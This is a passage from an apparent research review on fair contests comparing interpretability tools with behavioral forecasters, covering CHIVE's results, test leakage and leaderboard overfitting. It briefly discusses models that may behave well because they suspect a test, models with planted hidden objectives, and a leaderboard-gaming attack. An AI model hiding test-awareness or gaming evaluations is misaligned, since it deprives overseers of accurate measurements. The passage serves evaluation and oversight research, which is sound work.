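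The contest on mathematical reasoning that Štefánik and colleagues are organizing has the opposite limit. Its test set combines 30 unpublished problems with at least eight models, for roughly 240 cases, but the public data will cover every type of model in the test. Contestants may not train on extra labeled examples of the kinds of alteration in the final validation set. The results should show whether forecasts about familiar models carry over to new problems and, to some extent, to new alterations, but they will not show whether a method works on a model its designers have never studied. In an early trial on one model, a probe reached 58% accuracy and a classifier based on the model's internal confidence reached 69%, compared with 50% for guessing.

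Organizers can separate the two kinds of novelty by holding out models and shifts at the same time. Suppose they have 20 models and 10 kinds of shift. They could keep eight models and four shifts for the test, which divides the 200 pairs as follows:

| | Six studied shifts | Four held-out shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve studied models | 72 pairs for contestants to study | 48 pairs that test new situations |
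| Eight held-out models | 48 pairs that test new models | 32 pairs that test both |

If the interpretability side does well on familiar models but loses its advantage on new ones, its method probably depends on details of the models it studied. If it loses its advantage only on new shifts, the mechanisms it found may not operate under those shifts. The 32 pairs in the last cell come closest to testing whether looking inside a trained model reveals what it will do in new situations. However, they involve only eight models, so they provide far fewer than 32 independent tests.

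Organizers who cannot afford to train 20 large models from scratch can fine-tune copies of one model with different recipes and random seeds. The copies will resemble one another because they start from the same model, so it is better to hold out all the copies from a recipe than a random selection of copies. With only three or four recipes, the estimate will be very uncertain, as *Model validation in machine learning* warns about studies that hold out one hospital at a time.

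## Giving the behavioral side equal access, compute and effort

Holding out models and shifts stops a contestant from winning because it has already seen the answers, but it can still win because its opponent was weak. If the interpretability side has three months and a tool that took weeks to train, while the behavioral side has one prompt written in an afternoon, the score will mostly measure the difference in effort. Organizers have to decide what each side may see and do, and how much compute and effort it may use.

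### Behavioral baselines, from weak to strong

Organizers should run several behavioral forecasters of varying strength, because beating a strong one is better evidence for an interpretability method than beating a weak one. The table lists six, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Baseline | What it uses | What a method shows by beating it |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | How often claims of this kind turn out true | It can tell one case from another |
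| Training settings | Facts about the recipe, such as the network's size or where the coin lay | The weights contain something that the recipe does not reveal |
| Strong language model reading transcripts | The target model's past inputs and outputs | It adds to a careful reading |
| Asking the target model | The target model's answers about its own behavior | It adds to what the model can report |
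| Automated probing | New outputs on any permitted input | It adds to further experiments |
| Predictor trained on past cases | Thousands of earlier questions and their outcomes | It adds to long experience with similar cases |

The base rate takes almost no effort to compute, and a method that cannot beat it has shown no ability to judge individual cases. Training settings can also be a strong baseline. In the parentheses experiment, a formula that used only hyperparameters beat both attention-based methods when it had been fitted to networks with similar settings.

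Several capable language models should read the transcripts, because results can depend on which one is used. Poché and colleagues used four language models with up to 15 billion parameters as forecasters. Explanations slightly helped three of them but hurt the fourth, Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers recommend using several forecasters, reporting results for each and favoring better models. Scores also generally fell when the prompt explicitly told a forecaster to simulate another model. A baseline may therefore be weaker than it needs to be if nobody has tried to improve its prompt.

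Asking the target model what influenced its answer takes little compute but is unreliable. Karvonen and colleagues gave two models questions that contained a hint, such as a professor's opinion about the answer or the user's verdict on a moral dispute. They picked cases in which the model had gone along with the hint, then asked whether it would have answered differently without the hint. In half the cases, it would have. Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, answered yes at least 99% of the time whether or not the hint had mattered. The much larger Qwen3.5-397B answered no every time in the moral disputes. Claude Opus 4.8 did better by reading only the small model's transcripts. In the moral disputes, it judged that the hint had mattered in 67% of the cases where it had and 12% of those where it hadn't. Organizers should still include asking the target model as a baseline, because in Pando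 it beat every interpretability tool when the models had learned to give faithful explanations.

Automated probing lets the behavioral side run the target model on any input outside the held-out category. AuditBench showed that this probing needs good software for writing and running many prompts.

Karvonen and colleagues built a predictor from past cases by fine-tuning each Qwen model on claims with verified answers about its own behavior, about 37,000 for the small model and 40,000 for the large one. They then tested the models on claims from new conversations, including some that an automated red-teaming tool produced. Both models improved greatly and came within 0.03 AUROC of Opus 4.8 reading the same transcripts.

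The trained models were predicting themselves, which might have given them an advantage. To test this, Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same 23,944 claims about Qwen, then trained both on the same number of claims about Llama. Each time, the other model did as well as the one the claims described. Another group had found an advantage for self-prediction with the same two models in the narrower setting of planted hints, so the question is still open. But Karvonen and colleagues' result suggests that the behavioral side can train whatever model is convenient. If the behavioral side may learn from past cases, the interpretability side should be allowed to train its tools on them too.

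### What people gained from explanations

The problem of fair comparison arose in experiments with people before language models took over most of the forecasting. Hase and Bansal tested each student first without explanations and then with them, and credited any gain to the explanations. The gains were hard to measure precisely. LIME's 11-point gain on income records had a margin of error of about 9 points, as did the 9.5-point gain on altered inputs when the explanation compared a case with a similar known one. Some students also struggled to remember the 16 examples, which they could not consult while forecasting.

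Colin, Fel and colleagues objected in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2022) that the explanations always came second in this design, so practice could also account for a gain. They put different people in each condition and let them look back at the examples. They recruited 1,150 people online and analyzed the answers of 723 who passed their checks. In each of three rounds, with new images each time, participants studied five images with a classifier's decisions, then predicted its decisions on seven others.

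One group saw only the images and the classifier's decisions. Six other groups also saw heat maps, with a different attribution method for each group. They saw the maps while studying but not while forecasting, since a heat map could give away the answer. An eighth group saw heat maps unrelated to the classifier, to check whether any picture helps by making people pay more attention. On a scale where 1 means doing as well as with no explanation, this group scored 0.95, 1.02 and 0.94 on the three tasks, so the unrelated maps did not help.

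The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts for the group without explanations and for the group with the best-scoring heat maps on each task.

| Task | Evidence | After 5 examples | After 10 | After 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf or husky, where the classifier relied on the background | Decisions only | 55.7 | 66.2 | 62.9 |
| | Plus Grad-CAM heat maps | 77.6 | 85.7 | 84.1 |
| Two families of leaves | Decisions only | 70.1 | 76.8 | 78.6 |
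| | Plus Saliency heat maps | 83.2 | 88.7 | 82.4 |
| Two species of fox, with half the classifier's decisions wrong | Decisions only | 58.8 | 62.2 | 58.8 |
| | Plus Saliency heat maps | 61.7 | 60.2 | 58.2 |

With wolves and huskies, the heat maps raised people's scores by about 20 points, regardless of how many examples they had seen. With leaves, the gain was 13 points after five examples but only 4 after fifteen. Each figure comes from about 30 people answering seven questions, so the exact size of the decline is uncertain. None of the six methods helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that a heat map shows which part of an image the classifier uses but not what it detects there. Someone who learns that it uses the ears still doesn't know which ear shape it associates with which fox.

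One of these methods, Occlusion, would belong to the behavioral side, because it only covers parts of the image and records how the output changes. It scored 1.22 on the wolves and huskies task, compared with 1.34 for Grad-CAM, which uses the network's activations and gradients. On the leaves task it scored 1.10, and the best methods scored 1.13. Most of what people gained from explanations on these two tasks therefore didn't require access to the network's internals.

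### Counting effort

Hase and Bansal held the number of examples equal across methods and let people read at their own pace. They point out that researchers could instead equalize reading time, or the computing time that goes into producing the explanations. Each choice can favor a different method, so organizers should record several kinds of cost:

- researcher hours, including the time spent choosing prompts and settings;
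- compute for running the target model, the tools and the forecaster;
- tool calls and queries to the target model;
- the cost of building each tool before the contest starts.

Researcher hours are the hardest to compare, since a tool's inventor can do more with it in an hour than someone still learning to use it. An automated agent can make the comparison more even. As one check, Karvonen and colleagues left Claude Fable 5 running overnight to improve the prompts and settings for each interpretability tool. Organizers could give both sides the same agent for the same number of hours.

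Counting tool calls alone can mislead because one call may return a sentence and another may return hundreds of feature descriptions. The money spent and the amount of text the forecaster reads are better measures. The behavioral side should have a similar budget for querying the target model, which is its equivalent of a tool call.

A tool's building cost depends on how many forecasts will share it. If T is the cost of building the tool, m the cost of each further forecast and N the number of forecasts, the cost per forecast is

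c(N) = m + T/N.

This applies to behavioral methods too. Karvonen and colleagues spent about $26,000 on API fees for the 28,330 investigations behind the training data for Qwen3-8B. They tested the trained model on 1,497 held-out claims from ordinary conversations, so the fees came to about $17 a claim. Over 100,000 forecasts, they would come to 26 cents each. These figures leave out the cost of running and fine-tuning Qwen. Sparse autoencoders and similar tools work only for the model they were built for, so N resets to zero when a developer releases a new model. Organizers should report m and T separately, so that readers can work out the cost for the number of forecasts they expect to make.

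Unequal effort on the two sides can make one method look better than it is. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, trained classifiers on a language model's activations for 113 yes/no tasks, such as deciding whether a headline had been on a front page. They compared classifiers that used sparse autoencoder features with five ordinary kinds. When every classifier used only the last token of the text, the sparse autoencoders won on 2.2% of the tasks. In another test, on 60 tasks, they won 19.6% of the time when they could combine information from all the tokens and the ordinary classifiers still used only the last one. This fell to 8.7% once the ordinary classifiers could combine tokens too. All the classifiers used activations, so this was not a contest between interpretability and behavioral methods, but a reader who saw only the 19.6% result would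 have greatly overrated sparse autoencoders. Kantamneni and colleagues conclude that researchers should put as much effort into improving baselines as into improving the new method.

They also offer a useful way to compare sets of methods, called the "quiver of arrows". A researcher uses validation data to pick the best method from a set, records its score on separate test data, and then repeats the process with the new tool added to the set. Picking the winner on the test data would favor whichever side had entered more methods, because some of them would do well by luck. A contest could give each side its own quiver and apply the same rule.

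Because a tool's advantage can shrink as the other side learns more, organizers should report results at several budgets. Saliency would have looked very helpful in an experiment that reported results only after five leaf images, but might have looked hardly worth using in one that reported them only after fifteen. In Pando, the gradient method helped more with three examples than with ten. Organizers could choose three budgets in advance, such as an hour, a day and a month of work for each side, and publish both sides' scores at each. An advantage that lasts only for the first hour may still be valuable to someone who has to judge many models quickly.

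### How CHIVE finds and tests natural behaviors

The most direct comparison so far is the one that Karvonen and colleagues made with CHIVE. Nobody planted the behaviors, so the target model's training could not have left the marks that make planted objectives easier to find. For the main test, the system worked on 4,714 prompts, mostly from real conversations between users and chatbots, in four steps:

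1. **Sampling.** The target model answers each prompt 30 times.
2. **Screening.** Claude Opus 4.6 reads the 30 answers and rates how unexpected the behavior in them is on a scale from 1 to 5. The system keeps behaviors that score at least 3 and appear in at least 30% of the answers.
3. **Investigation.** An agent built on the same model runs about 10 to 15 experiments. In each one, it edits the prompt and collects 30 new answers, and a different model answers the yes/no question, whose wording was fixed during screening, for each.
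4. **Verification.** A judge model rates from 1 to 10 how well the experiments support the agent's explanation. The system averages five such ratings and keeps investigations that score at least 8.

An investigation like this costs about $1.90 in API fees. The agent's explanation may be wrong, so Karvonen and colleagues base the right answers in their test only on the measured effects of the edits.

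For the random-number function, the agent tried several edits to find out why Gemma got the range wrong in about 87% of its answers. The table shows four of these edits, with the labels they would receive under CHIVE's rules.

| Edit to the prompt | Wrong answers afterwards | Change, in points | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rename the parameters max and min to a and b | 3% | 83 | True |
| Rename them to upper and lower | 57% | 30 | Dropped |
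| Add a comment explaining what each parameter does | 73% | 13 | False |
| Show the function without the surrounding code | 93% | 7 | False |

The agent concluded that names suggesting a range had misled Gemma. The system would turn an edit like these into a claim that the edit changes the rate of the behavior by at least 30 points, then label the claim using the 50-point and 15-point limits.

Each investigation provides up to two true claims and two false ones. For the false ones, a model picks experiments that refuted a plausible explanation, such as the idea that the surrounding code had confused Gemma, so a forecaster can't score well just by rejecting implausible claims. Another model describes each edit without knowing its effect, so the wording can't reveal the answer.

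After the quality filters, 1,294 claims about Gemma remained. Of these, 682 were true, so a forecaster who always answered "true" would have been right 53% of the time.

### Three tools against a transcript

The forecaster in the main test was Claude Opus 4.8. In the transcript-only baseline, it read the conversation, the definition of the behavior, how often the behavior occurred and the proposed edit, and then gave the probability that the claim was true. In the other conditions, it could also make up to five calls to one of three tools that read Gemma's activations:

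- an activation oracle, which answers the forecaster's questions about the activations in a chosen stretch of the conversation;
- a natural-language autoencoder, which describes the activation at each token in words, for up to 32 tokens per call;
- a sparse autoencoder, which lists the 15 most active features at each token, each with a short description, for up to 32 tokens per call.

Karvonen and colleagues chose these tools because all three had helped in earlier audits of models with planted objectives. They repeated the test with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to check that the result didn't depend on Opus, or on using closely related models to write the claims and forecast them. The table gives the AUROC for each forecaster.

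| Forecaster | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the nine combinations beat its baseline. For Opus and GPT-5.5, the differences were tiny, but Gemini did much worse with the two autoencoders.

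The budget did not explain the result. With Opus as the forecaster, Karvonen and colleagues tried 2, 5 and 10 calls per claim, and 16, 32 and 64 tokens per call for the two autoencoders. The change in AUROC relative to the baseline ranged from −0.012 to +0.004, and every 95% confidence interval included zero. (At the standard setting, the natural-language autoencoder was 0.012 behind the baseline in this sweep, whereas the table above implies 0.006, but neither is a gain.) For conversations under 800 tokens, they also gave the forecaster the autoencoder's description of every token at once, so that it didn't have to choose where to look. Neither this nor the overnight tuning by Claude Fable 5 helped.

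They also repeated the test on Qwen3-8B and again found no gain. They had trained extra activation oracles for this model, and these did no better than the published one.

The behavioral side in this comparison was far from the strongest possible. It could not run the target model on other prompts and had not trained on past claims. The tools failed to improve on a forecaster that had read a single conversation, and a stronger behavioral method would have been even harder to improve on.

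### Why the tools could only read

Karvonen and colleagues did not let the forecaster change the prompt or the target model's activations. With either ability, it could have measured the outcome, at least approximately, instead of predicting it. If it could edit the prompt, it could rename max and min and see what happened, which is the experiment that decides whether the claim is true. Changing the activations can approximate that experiment. In activation patching, for instance, a researcher runs the model on the renamed version, copies some of the resulting activations into a run on the original, and checks whether the mistake disappears. Steering could imitate the edit more roughly by weakening the model's representation of a maximum where the name appears.

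The rule excludes intervention, which is one of the main ways interpretability researchers establish what a part of a network does. CHIVE's results therefore don't show what steering or patching could contribute. We also can't know how high a read-only forecaster could score, since some effects may be unpredictable without running the experiment. Karvonen and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing each tool with the transcript-only baseline instead of a perfect score.

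Organizers could use a looser rule for both sides that forbids runs on the prompt in question and its edited versions but allows experiments on all other permitted inputs. The interpretability side could then learn what a feature does in other conversations about code and apply that to Gemma's mistake, and the behavioral side could rename parameters in other functions. Both would still have to predict the effect of an edit they had not tried. The test would be trivial, though, if permitted inputs were too similar to it, because a forecaster who had renamed max and min in a nearly identical function would already have the answer.

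### How the tools changed the forecasts

With a tool, Opus changed its yes/no judgment on 8% to 16% of the claims, depending on the tool and on whether the claim was true. Most changes were toward predicting that the edit would have no effect. Ignoring the tools, as the investigator in AuditBench often did, therefore does not explain why they failed to help.

The results for the natural-language autoencoder show why this did not improve the forecasts. The tool mostly made the forecaster more skeptical, without helping it tell true claims from false ones. It changed the judgment on 16% of the true claims, and 82% of those changes were wrongly toward "no effect", so accuracy on the true claims fell from 73% to 63%. It changed the judgment on 10% of the false claims, and 84% of those changes were correctly toward "no effect", so accuracy on the false claims rose from 74% to 81%. Accuracy across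 all the claims fell by about two points.

To find out what was missing, Karvonen and colleagues had a language model search the autoencoder's descriptions of Gemma's activations for explicit statements that the edited feature caused the behavior. It found one for only 3 of 479 true claims (0.6%). The share rose to 1.2% when they searched every token in the conversations instead of only those the forecaster had asked about. The descriptions almost always covered the feature and the behavior but not the connection between them, so the forecaster had to guess the connection from clues such as a concept that appeared near the words where the behavior occurred.

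Weaker clues were more common. A second judge that wasn't told which claims were true found at least one supporting clue for 47% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones. Alone, these clues predicted the answers with an AUROC of 0.60, compared with 0.77 for the transcript-only forecaster on the same claims. Adding them to the forecaster's predictions raised its AUROC by only 0.001. The tool had found useful information, but the forecaster could already get nearly all of it from the conversation. These analyses depend on the judgments of language models, and Karvonen and colleagues treat them as exploratory.

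The autoencoder helped Opus in some cases and misled it in others. In one case where it helped, a user pasted in decompiled code, and Gemma wrongly explained an odd expression as a trick to prevent compiler optimization. Opus had to estimate the probability that Gemma would give the same explanation if it saw the expression alone. It first estimated 0.25 because it thought the surrounding code had led to the explanation. The autoencoder's descriptions repeatedly mentioned preventing optimization but never decompilers, so Opus concluded that Gemma had memorized the association and raised its estimate to 0.72. Gemma did give the same explanation.

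In another case, a user asked what kinds of goals streamers on the video site Twitch set, without naming a channel. Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc". The name appeared only once in the prompt, as the default value for a different tool, and changing that default stopped Gemma from looking up xqc. After reading the transcript, Opus gave the right answer a probability of 0.56. But the autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so Opus decided that Gemma had chosen a celebrity. It lowered the probability to 0.32 and got the claim wrong.

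### Can a test be useful when sampling would answer it?

Anyone who can run Gemma on the edited prompt can check whether a claim in this test is true. Thirty answers would settle most of these claims, probably with less compute than a forecast that uses five tool calls. Karvonen and colleagues accept that doing well on their test has no direct use, but they defend the test as a proxy for cases in which nobody can check the answer.

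Their argument starts from how developers use interpretability tools. Anthropic used them on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos 5 to look for things the models had not written down, such as a suspicion that they were being tested or thoughts about a grader. With no known right answer to check the results against, it was hard to judge how far to trust them. An evaluation needs questions with clear answers, and such questions can be settled in other ways, so any test will be a stand-in for the practical use. CHIVE's questions have the same form as the practical ones, because they ask why a model did something unexpected. On this view, a tool that improved on the baseline would deserve somewhat more trust elsewhere, and a tool that fails when the cause is easy to check is unlikely to do better when the cause is hard to find.

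This is a reasonable argument, but the second inference is weaker than it looks. The cases in CHIVE may be easier for everyone, including the forecaster that reads only the transcript, because the cause is a phrase or detail in the prompt, where both sides can see it. If a model behaves well because it suspects a test, without saying so, the transcript may contain no sign of the cause, and a tool that reads activations could provide useful information. Karvonen and colleagues give a similar explanation for the tools' earlier successes on models with planted objectives. In those models, the tools often revealed a concept that appeared nowhere in the prompt, and an investigator could succeed by looking for anything out of place. Natural behaviors with causes in the prompt don't produce that kind of anomaly.

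Detecting a concept is also different from showing that it caused a behavior. The tools could usually find both the edited feature and the behavior in Gemma's activations, which suggests that they can often detect what a model is representing, but they failed to connect the two. So the result gives more reason to doubt a claim that suspicion of being tested caused a model to behave well than a claim that the suspicion was present.

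The selection of behaviors also limits the test. Karvonen and colleagues kept behaviors that a prompt edit could change cleanly, so their proxy is only as good as the overlap between such causes and the ones people use interpretability tools to find. They are somewhat optimistic because many of the claims depend on how the model interpreted its input, such as an ambiguous sentence. All the edits also start from a conversation in which the forecaster has already seen the behavior, so CHIVE tests forecasting under small changes. It doesn't show how the same tools would do on larger shifts, such as a new language or a new conflict between goals.

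All three tools read activations. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that activations may not be enough to establish causes, in which case a tool would need to trace the network's weights or circuits. Alternatively, the activations may contain the information but the tools may not yet extract it, which training them on CHIVE's data might fix. Pando provides no evidence that circuits will be enough, since circuit tracing did no better than the baseline there, but its target models were small and their training may have damaged them. An entry that traces circuits in an ordinary model and forecasts the effects of CHIVE's edits would directly test the first explanation.

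## Keeping the test shift hidden

A contest fails if facts about the test reach a contestant before the forecasts are fixed, even with good questions, a new shift and equal budgets. This can happen without anyone cheating. A researcher who picks a network layer because it scored best on the test cases has used the answers, and a language model may have been exposed to them through a published paper. The table lists five common leaks.

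| How the shift leaks | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The people who built a tool have watched the model under the shift | Their lead disappears on a shift that someone invented after they finished | Freeze both sides' methods before writing the test cases and running the model |
| A side chose layers, thresholds or prompts by their scores on the shift | The score drops on a fresh batch of cases of the same kind | Make these choices on other shifts and open the test once |
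| A tool's training data overlap with the test | The tool does better on cases in its training data than on similar new ones | Publish the tool's training data, then remove or replace the overlapping cases |
| A language-model forecaster has read the published result | It forecasts well when told only the names of the model and the shift | Use outcomes that nobody has published, and cut off internet access |
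| Contestants query a leaderboard repeatedly | Public scores exceed scores on cases that the leaderboard never used | Limit what each query reveals and rank contestants on separate cases |

### People who have watched the model

A model's developers are among the people best placed to interpret it, and they may have used it for months. They can design a tool around a weakness they remember, even without seeing a test case. Asking them to ignore what they know is unlikely to work, so organizers should write the test cases after both sides have frozen their methods.

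First Proof, a project by mathematicians that tests AI systems on research problems, shows how to run such a schedule. Its first round used ten problems whose solutions had never appeared online. According to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, participants had one week, and the solutions stayed encrypted until February 13, 2026. Encryption kept the answers secret until then, but it couldn't enforce the rule against human mathematical input. OpenAI's models worked alongside human experts, and the company's chief scientist conceded that the methodology left a lot to be desired.

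In its stricter third round, First Proof (2026) tested five systems between October 2 and 5, giving each 24 hours and no human input. Thirty reviewers then graded anonymized solutions, and the organizers published the problems, solutions, referee reports, costs and system logs on October 14. A prediction contest could follow the same order. Organizers should publish the test set after scoring so that outsiders can check it. The next contest then needs a new shift, just as First Proof plans a new batch of problems for January 2027.

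### Settings chosen on the test cases

Every interpretability method involves choices, such as which layer to read, how strong a signal must be to count, and how to present the output to the forecaster. If a researcher makes these choices by checking the test score, the score no longer measures how well the method forecasts new situations.

One of the developers of Pando, the benchmark of models with planted decision rules, has described doing this by accident. Several times, he adjusted the prompts and the software around the forecaster until they worked on his test examples. He then found that he had looked only at the output that supported the method, or that the improvement was not statistically significant. This happened even though he was designing a benchmark to catch methods that don't work.

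A milder version of this problem can affect published comparisons. Zhong and colleagues tested 18 variants of their forecasters and reported the best variant from each family of methods in their main results. If they used the same models to choose the best variant and to score it, the score will be slightly too high, and more so for families with more variants. The bias is probably small with 720 models, but the reported gains were only three to five points.

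Choosing settings on separate validation data removes the bias only if the validation data come from other shifts. A threshold chosen this way may be wrong for the test shift. For example, one that works for rephrased questions may not work for questions in Portuguese, so a method could lose when a better threshold would have won. The contest should still not allow tuning on the test shift, because people who use forecasts in practice can't tune the threshold on situations that haven't happened yet.

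### Training data that overlap with the test

A sparse autoencoder learns its features from a target model's activations, and an activation oracle learns from activations paired with text. If those activations came from the model's runs on the test cases, either tool may have learned something about how the model behaves on those cases.

Pando used sparse autoencoders that other researchers had trained on the original Gemma model, and did not adapt them to the fine-tuned models. Cost was a main reason. Another was the concern that training the tools on relevant data from the fine-tuned models would in effect leak extra examples of the models' decisions, giving the interpretability side more than the ten examples that everyone else saw. As a result, the tools may fit the fine-tuned models badly, and their poor results may not reflect what a well-fitted tool could do.

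Data rules should therefore treat test inputs and outcomes differently. It can be fair to let both sides read unlabeled test inputs, for example to realign dictionaries under a shift. Activations from when the model writes its answer are different because they can reveal the outcome even without labels.

The target model's training data can also overlap with the test, which removes the shift. Zhong and colleagues trained their models on about 1,000 differently worded templates, then tested them in one fixed format that had not appeared in training. This shift in wording is small, but it stops a model from relying on the layout of its training examples.

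### A forecaster that has read the answer

Many of the best-known examples of goal misgeneralization no longer work as test cases. A language model trained on text about the coin agent can predict, without studying any recordings, that the agent will run past the coin. The model's developers may not know whether its training data included the paper describing the agent.

Mathematics benchmarks have the same problem. *MathArena* (Balunovic et al., 2025) found strong signs that contamination had affected language models' results on AIME 2024, an American school competition. It therefore tests models on newly released competitions. At publication, it had covered more than 50 models and 162 problems.

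To detect such a leak, organizers can give the forecaster only the model's name and a description of the shift. A good score might mean that the forecaster has read the result or that the result is easy to guess. Organizers can tell these apart by including a variant with a different outcome, such as the agent trained with the coin moved in 2% of the levels. A forecaster that knows about this change but still confidently predicts the famous failure is probably repeating what it has read.

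Organizers can keep an existing result hidden by using a forecaster whose training ended before the result appeared and removing its internet access. But that forecaster may be weaker than the latest models. Producing new outcomes is better if organizers have the resources, because both sides can then use the strongest forecaster available.

### Twenty tries on 240 cases

Repeated attempts raise the best score even when nobody has any skill. Suppose a test has n independent yes/no cases, half of them true, and k contestants each submit random guesses. The best of the k scores will average about

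0.5 + z(k) · √(0.25/n),

where z(k) is the average of the largest of k draws from a standard normal distribution. For n = 240, the square root is about 0.032. For k = 20, z(k) is about 1.87, so the best of the twenty submissions will average 56%. The same calculation applies to one team that tries twenty unrelated settings of a useless tool.

Overlap between cases makes this worse. Suppose the 240 cases come from 30 problems, each given to eight models. A submission's forecasts may depend only on the problem, and so be the same for all eight models. If the models also succeed or fail together, the test effectively has 30 cases, and the best of twenty unskilled submissions will average about 67%. Real overlap would be less extreme, so the figure should be between 56% and 67%.

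Contestants can do much better than the luckiest guess if they learn from each score before submitting again. Statisticians call this adaptive reuse of a test set. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe a simple attack:

1. Submit many lists of random answers and record the scores.
2. Keep every list that scored at least 50%.
3. For each case, submit the answer that most of the kept lists gave.

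Each kept list agrees with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and combining the lists by majority vote adds up these small advantages. On 240 cases with exact scores, the best of 100 random lists would score about 58%, but the combined list would average about 64%. With 400 random lists, the combined list would average about 76%. All of these lists would average 50% on fresh cases.

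An honest team can get the same effect more slowly by keeping each change that raises its score and dropping the rest. Some of the changes it keeps will have helped only by luck.

### Revealing less with each query

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated this mistake with records that each had 10,000 random attributes and a random label. An analyst selected attributes that correlated with the label in the training set, and kept those whose correlation had the same sign in the holdout set, the data reserved for testing. A classifier built from 500 of these attributes scored more than 63% on both sets, although no classifier could have beaten 50% on new data. The holdout set was no longer a fair test because the analyst had used it to choose the attributes.

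Their remedy, Thresholdout, controls the analyst's access to the holdout set. When the analyst submits a classifier, Thresholdout compares the classifier's average scores on the training and holdout sets.

- If the two are close, it returns the training score, so the analyst learns only that the classifier passed.
- If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the holdout score with some random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
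- When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The threshold is also slightly random, so the analyst can't work out the exact holdout score by submitting classifiers close to the threshold. In the simulation, Thresholdout's estimates were accurate to within its tolerance of four points. In a second simulation, where 20 attributes did carry information about the label, the analyst still found a good classifier.

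Thresholdout would need changes to suit a prediction contest, because it assumes that training and holdout data come from the same source, and a contest deliberately makes them different. Many honest methods would score lower under the shift, and each would use up some of Thresholdout's budget. Dwork and colleagues note that their guarantee also holds for any other way of estimating the score beforehand. A contestant could therefore state the accuracy it expects under the shift and learn only whether that estimate was about right.

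Holdout size is a harder problem. The guarantee needs at least about 3,000 cases (ignoring a constant factor) to keep errors within five points over 100 queries with 95% confidence. The simulation worked with looser settings than the theory requires, but it had 10,000 holdout records.

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder specifically for leaderboards. It publishes a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. In a version that needs no tuning, the margin is one standard error of the difference between the two submissions' scores. If a team's new submission differs from its previous best on a fifth of 240 cases, it has to gain about three percentage points for its published score to change.

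Blum and Hardt tested the Ladder against their attack on 4,000 leaderboard labels, with 8,000 others held back. A conventional leaderboard, modeled on Kaggle's, reported scores much better than chance for answers that did no better than chance on the held-back labels. The Ladder's scores were only slightly biased. They also replayed 1,785 submissions from a real Kaggle competition and got nearly the same ranking as the original leaderboard, though that competition had shown little overfitting. Blum and Hardt offer a reason why reusing test data sometimes does little harm. If every team uses the leaderboard only to check whether a new submission clearly beats its previous best, the teams are in effect following the Ladder's rule.

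The method assumes that each team has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of cases needed to keep the error within ε grows roughly as M/ε³, where M is the number of accounts a participant holds. Keeping it within five points takes about 8,000 cases per account, ignoring constants and logarithms. A contest with a few hundred cases is much too small for either guarantee.

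Small contests can do better with separate test sets for the leaderboard and the final ranking. Kaggle already computes its public leaderboard on one part of the test data and its final ranking on another. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) similarly proposes that researchers explore freely on one set and confirm their findings on a guarded holdout before publication. Contest organizers could run the public leaderboard on one shift and keep a different shift for a single final test. Randomly splitting data from one shift into two sets would protect against lucky leaderboard scores, but contestants would still learn what kind of shift to expect.

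### The AIMO Interpretability Challenge

The AIMO Interpretability Challenge, a mathematical reasoning contest that Štefánik and colleagues proposed for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS 2026, has to deal with most of these leaks. It is named after the AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO), which tests AI systems on unpublished competition problems. Entrants receive a problem, a model that answered it correctly and a type of alteration, and their program has to predict whether the model would still answer correctly after the alteration.

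The alterations include rephrasing the problem, renaming its variables, moving it to a different setting, and adding typing errors or irrelevant information. Mathematicians also edit the problems, sometimes leaving them without a solution. For one triangle problem, they wrote a short program that calculates the answer from the side lengths, so the organizers can generate new versions with known answers. GPT-5.2 solved the original in every run, but the rephrased version in only 60% of runs. On another problem, adding irrelevant information cut the accuracy of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 from 60% to 20%. Štefánik and colleagues picked these examples to show that the method works, so the examples aren't evidence of how often models fail.

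The data consist of 180 problems from AIMO, the Japanese Mathematical Olympiad and the last two years of AIME. Entrants can study 150 of them, which give about 1,200 cases across at least eight models. The other 30 are private and give about 240 test cases. Štefánik and colleagues say that half the problems in each set have not appeared online before, and they plan to report scores for published and unpublished problems separately. A gap between the two scores could show that memory helped an entrant or a target model.

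The main rules address several of the leaks:

- **Data.** Teams may not use extra labeled examples of the alterations in the final validation set. They may use unlabeled data and labeled examples of other alterations.
- **Signals.** Teams may use weights, activations, token probabilities and any black-box statistics.
- **Running the entry.** Teams submit a program that runs on the organizers' servers without an internet connection, so it can't look up a problem or send one out.
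- **Compute.** Each program has one hour per problem on a machine with eight graphics processors.
- **Report.** Ranked teams must describe their methods so that the organizers can check that they followed the rules.

A track for models with fewer than ten billion parameters makes it easier to enter methods that take a lot of compute to train, such as sparse autoencoders. The compute limit applies only to the final run. Teams can apply for up to 10,000 hours on H200 processors for development, so a team with a large grant could try many more settings than a team without one.

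Some leaks remain. The target models come from the top AIMO entries, and former AIMO participants may enter, so a team could be judging a model it built. Because the public data cover every type of model in the test, an entrant could also learn which models are usually brittle and ignore the problems. A baseline that always predicts each model's most common training label would show how well this works.

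The leaderboard is the largest risk. The organizers plan to show entrants their scores on the private test set in real time, with an unspecified limit on the number of submissions. They expect 20 to 40 good submissions from different teams, so luck could decide the ranking even if each team had only one try. They plan to report confidence intervals and paired significance tests for the final submissions, but standard versions of these don't correct for what teams learned from earlier scores. The organizers could avoid this by showing live scores on some of the training problems instead and using the private set only once.

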